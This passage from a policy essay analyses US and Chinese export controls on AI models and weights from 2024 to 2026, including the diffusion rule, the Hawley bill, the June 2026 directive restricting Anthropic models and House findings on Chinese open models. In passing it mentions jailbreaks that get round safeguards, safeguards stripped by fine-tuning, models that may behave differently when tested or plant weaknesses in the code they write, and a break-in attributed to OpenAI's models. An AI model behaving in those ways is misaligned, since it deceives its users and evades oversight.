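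The Bureau reasonably answered that it wanted to control only abilities that an adversary could not already download. The rule therefore also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open one. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open model scores 70 on a set of standard tests. A closed model that scores 65 needs no licence, because nobody has a reason to steal it, but one that scores 80 needs a licence. This exemption applies the marginal-risk test to closed models. A country that downloads weights still needs chips to run them, so chip controls remain useful after a model is public.

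This answer works as long as the best models stay closed. But the exemption covered any published model, however capable, even though the reasons for it depended on conditions in January 2025. An American company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a company in Poland, which was not among the favoured places, and the Bureau would normally have refused. The American company could have posted the same weights on the internet, where the PLA could download them, without a licence. Publication would also have exempted every closed model of equal or lesser ability from the rule.

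The policy was consistent enough for models like those that existed in January 2025, but it would not have been for an open release at the frontier. Such a release was plausible, since Meta had said it intended to keep publishing better models, and the Foundation for American Innovation had warned about this possibility two months earlier. Officials may have assumed that no company would give away its most valuable product, and they could have amended the rule if one had.

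The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind and replace it. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, reports that the administration thought the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither objection concerned open models, which the rule had exempted. The older chip controls on China remained in place.

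### DeepSeek R1 and the Hawley bill

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the diffusion rule came out. Training its base model had taken about 3% of the computing power that triggered the Bureau's control on closed weights, yet R1 performed well enough to alarm American investors and politicians. It was an early sign of how roughly computing power measures a model's ability. The Bureau had warned of this limitation and said that better measures might appear.

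R1 weakened the argument that people had drawn from ChatBIT. In November 2024 they could still claim that China's military needed American open models, though the evidence was already poor. After R1, a Chinese officer could download a strong model made in Hangzhou, so withholding the next Llama would have deprived him of much less. This mattered for decisions about future releases, the only ones Congress or the Bureau could still affect. It did not change what Llama had contributed in 2023, when Chinese models were weaker.

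Before DeepSeek released R1, most of the concern in Washington was about American models reaching China. Afterwards, politicians also worried about Americans using Chinese models, and about whether DeepSeek had copied closed American models, which a House committee took up in April.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act nine days after R1's release. According to the early 2025 Just Security essay, it would have banned both exports of AI models to China and imports from China, including open models. Under the export ban, a developer that could not keep Chinese users from downloading a model could have complied only by checking every user or not publishing the model. The bill would have restricted American open models more directly than any other measure proposed in these months. But the essay connects the renewed interest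 in regulating open models to DeepSeek, not to ChatBIT. Congress has not passed the bill, and in 2026 American companies were still openly using Qwen.

The essay proposes that developers assess each model's risks before deciding how to release it, under independent oversight. They would keep publishing low-risk models and give dangerous ones only to vetted researchers. That would be more precise than banning exports to one country, but it would fail if the researchers leaked the weights, as happened with LLaMA 1. The essay argues more convincingly that a state like China may already have access to powerful closed models, while terrorists and other smaller groups may depend more on open ones. If so, those groups are a better example than a foreign army for people who want to restrict open weights.

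In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which described open models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and called for leading American ones "founded on American values". The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed to help, for example by making computing power easier for start-ups and universities to obtain. It also promised stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Both administrations therefore restricted chips but left developers free to publish, although Trump's officials wanted more open models, whereas Biden's had mainly tolerated them.

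### Did ChatBIT change any decision?

The case did not lead the United States to restrict its open models. McCaul cited it in support of his bill, the Just Security essay cited it in arguing against the bill, and Sarah Wynn-Williams raised it in her Senate testimony of April 2025.

Decisions that rest on the case are much harder to find. The Bureau did not mention ChatBIT or Llama in its reasons for exempting published weights. It wrote that it had been consulting experts across the government on the new controls for the past year, which means much of that work came before November 2024. If ChatBIT had influenced the decision, one would expect the Bureau to have restricted published weights rather than exempted them. Officials may have discussed the case in private, and it may have made some of them more cautious, but there is no sign of this in the public documents.

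One better explanation for the lack of restrictions is the law. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student article in a Berkeley law journal, explains that the 2018 export law requires regulators to weigh three things before they control an emerging technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. For a model like LLaMA-13B in late 2024, all three counted against a control. Chinese companies had better models, American developers were building on Llama, and the file had already been copied widely. Cremean argues that agencies have imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective for reasons like these.

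Politics also discouraged restrictions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered both open and closed models. The open-source community and parts of the industry fiercely opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, a month before the ChatBIT reports. The later Just Security essay cites that backlash as one reason the diffusion rule left open models out. After R1's release, few politicians wanted to hold back American open models just as Chinese ones were catching up.

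The US government has remained reluctant to restrict open-weight models, even after it began to control closed ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest closed models, but the voluntary review framework the White House completed that August apparently does not cover open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration, after the alarm over Chinese models, may want more American open-weight models.

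## How did strong Chinese open models change the argument in Washington?

In November 2024 American politicians worried that China's military was using an American open-weight model, but by November 2026 they were more worried about American companies using Chinese ones. Two House committees published the report of their inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) and accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

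John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, had co-sponsored the ENFORCE Act in 2024. Now he and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, were asking President Trump to help American companies publish more models. They could have made this request while remaining as suspicious of China as before, because the best downloadable models were now Chinese and holding back an ordinary American release would no longer keep much from the PLA.

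Chinese models also had many users. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, in October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate their market share, since large customers can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters had also found an Alibaba model on a US government website, where visitors could use it to search proposed federal regulations.

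It is harder to tell how much any one company relies on these models. Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Qwen. A year later, with Congress investigating, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models and that American service providers operated the few Chinese models it used.

### Which parts of the 2024 argument survive?

Later Chinese releases don't change the fact that PLA-linked researchers built a military tool on Llama, which is premise 1 of the original argument. Premise 2, that the tool was useful, has gained only a little indirect support. Strong open-weight models have since proved useful for hacking, but nobody has shown that a tool built on Llama helped the PLA.

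Strong Chinese open models have most weakened premise 3, that the PLA had no equally good substitute. That premise would hold for an American model released in late 2026 only if the model were better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at something the PLA wants to do. Premise 4 still partly holds, because closing an American model delays copying by some months, but it doesn't restrict access to a model that a company in Beijing publishes.

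The argument that publishing weights arms adversaries, made about Meta in 2024, also raises the question of whether Zhipu and Moonshot are now arming the United States. An American agency can download GLM-5.3 as easily as a Chinese institute could download Llama 2. The US military would usually gain almost nothing from doing so, because it can buy access to stronger closed models at home. A small state or a criminal group without that option could gain much more.

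The newer worry, dependence, concerns what users would lose if they had to give a model up. The uplift formula needs only small changes to measure it:

*dependence = value with the Chinese model − value with the best remaining option*

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year to run its customer service on a Chinese open-weight model, and a closed American model would do the same work for $3 million. A ban on the Chinese model would cost the company $2 million a year. If an American open-weight model could do the work for $1.2 million, the ban would cost only $200,000.

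In 2024 people feared open release partly because nobody could reverse it, but that irreversibility now protects American users. Meta could not take LLaMA-13B back from the ChatBIT team, and Alibaba cannot take back the copies of Qwen that American companies have downloaded. However, a Chinese developer can withhold its next model or charge more for it. The House committees say that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares this with the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment, in that the weights are free but users come to depend on the products and services sold around them.

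The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee also compare Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought this cheap equipment for years, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that a model is even harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This argument is good on tracing but weaker on removal, which the committees say takes up to months of work for a model and years for equipment. The Armed Police group switched its base model from GLM-6B to GLM3-6B without apparent difficulty, though moving to another developer's model could take more work.

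The PLA's use of Llama plays little part in this dispute. None of the House report's five findings concerns it, and neither Uren's account of the quarrel in July nor the Reuters report on disclosure mentions it. Reuters mentions Meta only as the maker of Muse Glimmer, one of the American alternatives to Chinese models. When the committees discuss the PLA, they cite alleged visits to Zhipu by military personnel. Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony in April 2025 may have been the last prominent use of the Llama case in Congress, and she used it mainly to attack Meta's dealings with China.

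### The June directive and the model released a day later

Washington's most drastic action against an AI model in 2026 targeted a closed American one. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the ban included foreigners on Anthropic's staff.

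Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the directive required a licence for access by any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

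Accounts of the reason differ. According to an article in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific national security reason. Officials also feared that Chinese military intelligence would use the models. With this decision, the United States applied export controls for the first time to a model instead of to the chips that train it. The diffusion rule would have controlled models earlier but never took full effect.

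On 13 June Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with very few conditions. Zhipu advertised it as a model that any business could download and run across borders. *Lawfare* calls the release "the market's reply", though Zhipu can hardly have prepared it overnight, so the timing was probably luck. The Commerce Department could shut off Fable 5 because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, but it could not do the same to GLM-5.2, even though Zhipu was already on its Entity List.

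A listing restricts what Americans may sell to a company, but doesn't by itself stop them from downloading what the company has published. Zhipu is listed, yet Hugging Face, an American company, ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article based on reporting by Axios, says that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively block" American access to their technology. Zhipu's example suggests otherwise, at least for published weights, though a listing might deter cautious companies.

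### Did Washington carry out its threats?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Days before the planned release, Michael Kratsios accused the company of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reports. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

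Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. Sanctions could still have hurt the company by cutting it off from customers or suppliers, but they could not have undone the release.

American companies were divided over open-weight models. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied it every three to five months to ban them. Nvidia took the other side in its July letter. Free models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones, but companies that run free models need chips, which Nvidia sells.

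It seemed certain to Uren that the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List to protect American models. Four months later it had not added any for that reason. On 18 November Reuters reported that US officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

The following Monday, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in South-East Asia, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. In June 2024 Apex had paid up to $474 million in advance to Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing power, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted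 restricted chips and has promised to fight the listing. The case may affect how much computing power Alibaba can get, but the department did not blacklist Apex for distillation or for publishing Qwen.

The Pentagon had already added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of Chinese military companies in June. That list keeps companies from winning US defence contracts but lets them do other business in the country (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*). The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company is affiliated with China's industry ministry, a reason that again has little to do with open weights.

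By November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a much milder measure that would require American companies to list on their websites the Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, but Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining support.

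### Where can controls still work?

Khawam concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a government can block something before it spreads. The measures that officials took or discussed in 2026, and the one they avoided, suggest four possible chokepoints.

| Where the government can act | Example | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
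|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | The June directive to Anthropic | New use of the model | Training on answers that others have already saved |
| American weights before publication | None in 2026 | An American release | A Chinese release |
| Advanced chips | The listing of Apex and six other companies | Some training and large-scale use | Use of a finished model on chips already in China |
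| American companies that use Chinese models | The disclosure plan | Some use by companies that obey US law | Use by the PLA or anyone else abroad |

Only the first three could limit what the PLA gets. The last one concerns American customers, which is a reasonable aim for reducing dependence but doesn't address uplift. People who move from one worry to the other can easily propose a measure that addresses the wrong one.

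The R Street Institute takes a stricter view than Khawam, arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. The June directive is a partial exception, since Anthropic could cut people off by controlling its own servers. But the episode also supports R Street's doubts, because Anthropic could not pick out the foreigners the directive covered and could only block everyone or no one.

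The most obvious time to restrict an American open model is before its developer publishes the weights, and the government has not done so. The voluntary review framework that the White House completed in August lets the government examine new models before release, but it apparently doesn't cover open-weight ones. The exception is odd because a developer can't correct or withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

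There is a practical case for the exception, though. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to an American review. Reviewing only American open-weight models would slow the companies that the administration wants to see compete with Chinese developers, and the PLA could use Chinese models in the meantime.

### An American alternative

The House report makes 12 recommendations, grouped under five headings. The committees put "Build the American Alternative" first. Smalley lists several of the measures:

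- an American open-weight AI initiative;
- a standard for where companies get their models;
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components in a product much as a label lists ingredients;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The other headings cover shared warnings about threats, penalties for illicit distillation, and cooperation with allies. Smalley's summary includes no limit on American open releases.

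The American alternative makes the restrictions cheaper. In the customer-service example, it cut the cost of a ban from $2 million a year to $200,000. A government that bans Chinese models before finding substitutes imposes the full cost on its own companies and gives them a reason to evade the ban. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will, as always, ignore security to save money upfront. If he is right, they will change models mainly when an American one costs about the same.

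The two chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They made the appeal hours after Trump returned from a notably warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

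American companies already publish open models. Besides Muse Glimmer, the two Reuters reports name Nvidia's Nemotron, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Reflection AI's Beam. The committees consider none of them competitive. Subsidised computing would lower the cost of training and might improve performance. It would do less to lower the cost of running a model, which depends on the model's design and the price of chips and electricity.

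Congress was already considering something similar. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025 relied on bans instead.

The 2024 worry also applies to the American alternative, because the PLA could download that too. The PLA would gain little from a model that only matched Chinese ones, and a customer-service model could compete on price without being any better at military work. But a subsidised American developer would have good reason to overtake its Chinese rivals, since customers prefer better models.

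An open-weight model as good as the best closed ones would make the PLA much better at hacking, at least until a Chinese company caught up. A government that funds open models therefore has to decide how far ahead of Chinese open models they may be. It could, for example, fund models up to the level of the best Chinese release and review anything stronger before publication.

### Restrict, test or compete?

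The case for restricting American releases is now narrower than it was in 2024 but easier to defend. Its supporters no longer have to claim that a model like Llama 2 mattered. They can point to closed models that are months ahead of anything China has published and argue that nobody should give that lead away. The argument's weakness in 2026 is that no American company has openly released such a model, and restrictions on American releases would do nothing to stop Chinese models from spreading.

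Supporters of limits on Chinese models also fear what the models may do inside American systems, a concern that doesn't depend on the PLA getting anything. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own machines. Doing so keeps customers' data from going to China, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. A coding model could, in principle, leave weaknesses in the programs it writes.

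Uren opposes an outright ban on Chinese open models. He says American companies choose them because they are cheap, can run on the companies' own hardware, and have proved capable at cybersecurity work. Limits on federal contractors seem easier to defend than a general ban, because the government can write them into contracts and they would cover the most sensitive uses first.

The technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy wants the government to treat open and closed models alike. In Tech Policy Press, he argues that a mandatory safety review is ineffective unless the government also bans models that fail it, including open-weight ones. Some people object that requiring safeguards on open-weight models is pointless because anyone can strip them out. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to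 leave safeguards out.

He is right that imperfect safeguards can be worth having, but the comparison with closed models is too generous to open-weight ones, because a closed developer can still cut off people who misuse its model. A sensible review would test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, since a military that downloaded one would probably use it without them.

MacCarthy also addresses the objection that nobody can enforce a ban. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The objection is strong for Chinese models but weak for American ones, because an American model that fails a review before publication need never be released. A Chinese model that fails is already on computers everywhere, and a ban can only keep law-abiding Americans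 from using it. So even if the government applied the same test to both, it would withhold only American models from the PLA.

People who want to compete by releasing open models have the best explanation of why Washington changed its mind. A Just Security essay of August 2026 grants that export controls, particularly those on machines for making advanced chips, still impose costs and delays. But it argues that they can't determine who leads in AI, because people all over the world now improve and adapt published models. In June, for instance, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen.

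But the essay concedes that controls may buy time, and that delay may make them worth keeping even if they can't decide who leads. Its argument works better against people who expect controls to win the competition than against people who want to keep one dangerous model from the PLA until defenders have had time to prepare.

### Beijing's own doubts

China's government may be starting to accept a version of the 2024 American argument. Until recently, publishing open models suited both Chinese companies and the state. Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". The State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees.

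By July 2026, however, Uren was citing reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. In November, the committees wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

Uren and the committees explain this differently. Uren thinks the Chinese government will not tolerate for long increasingly capable models whose safeguards can be removed. The committees see a commercial plan to make foreigners dependent on cheap Chinese models and then tighten the terms. Both motives could be at work. If Beijing fears misuse, it would hold back the models that are best at hacking, at home as well as abroad, while if it wants leverage, it would hold back the models that foreign businesses most want, whatever their military value.

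Fear of the US military is probably not the main motive, since American forces can use stronger closed models. But publishing the weights does give foreign armies an advantage against the PLA, which is buying tools based on DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone with the same weights can study how those models fail and practise misleading them, which would be much harder with a model that stayed inside China.

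A Chinese export control would face the same problem as an American one. To keep a model in China, Beijing would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights or limit them to approved users, as Zhipu briefly did with GLM-5.3.

Beijing could do this far more effectively than Washington, because it has authority over Chinese developers before they publish. American companies would then lose access to the newest Chinese models, which would strengthen the committees' case for an American alternative. The PLA could presumably still get those models from their developers. When American officials judge what an American release would add, they would therefore be wrong to assume that the best published Chinese model is the best one the PLA can get.
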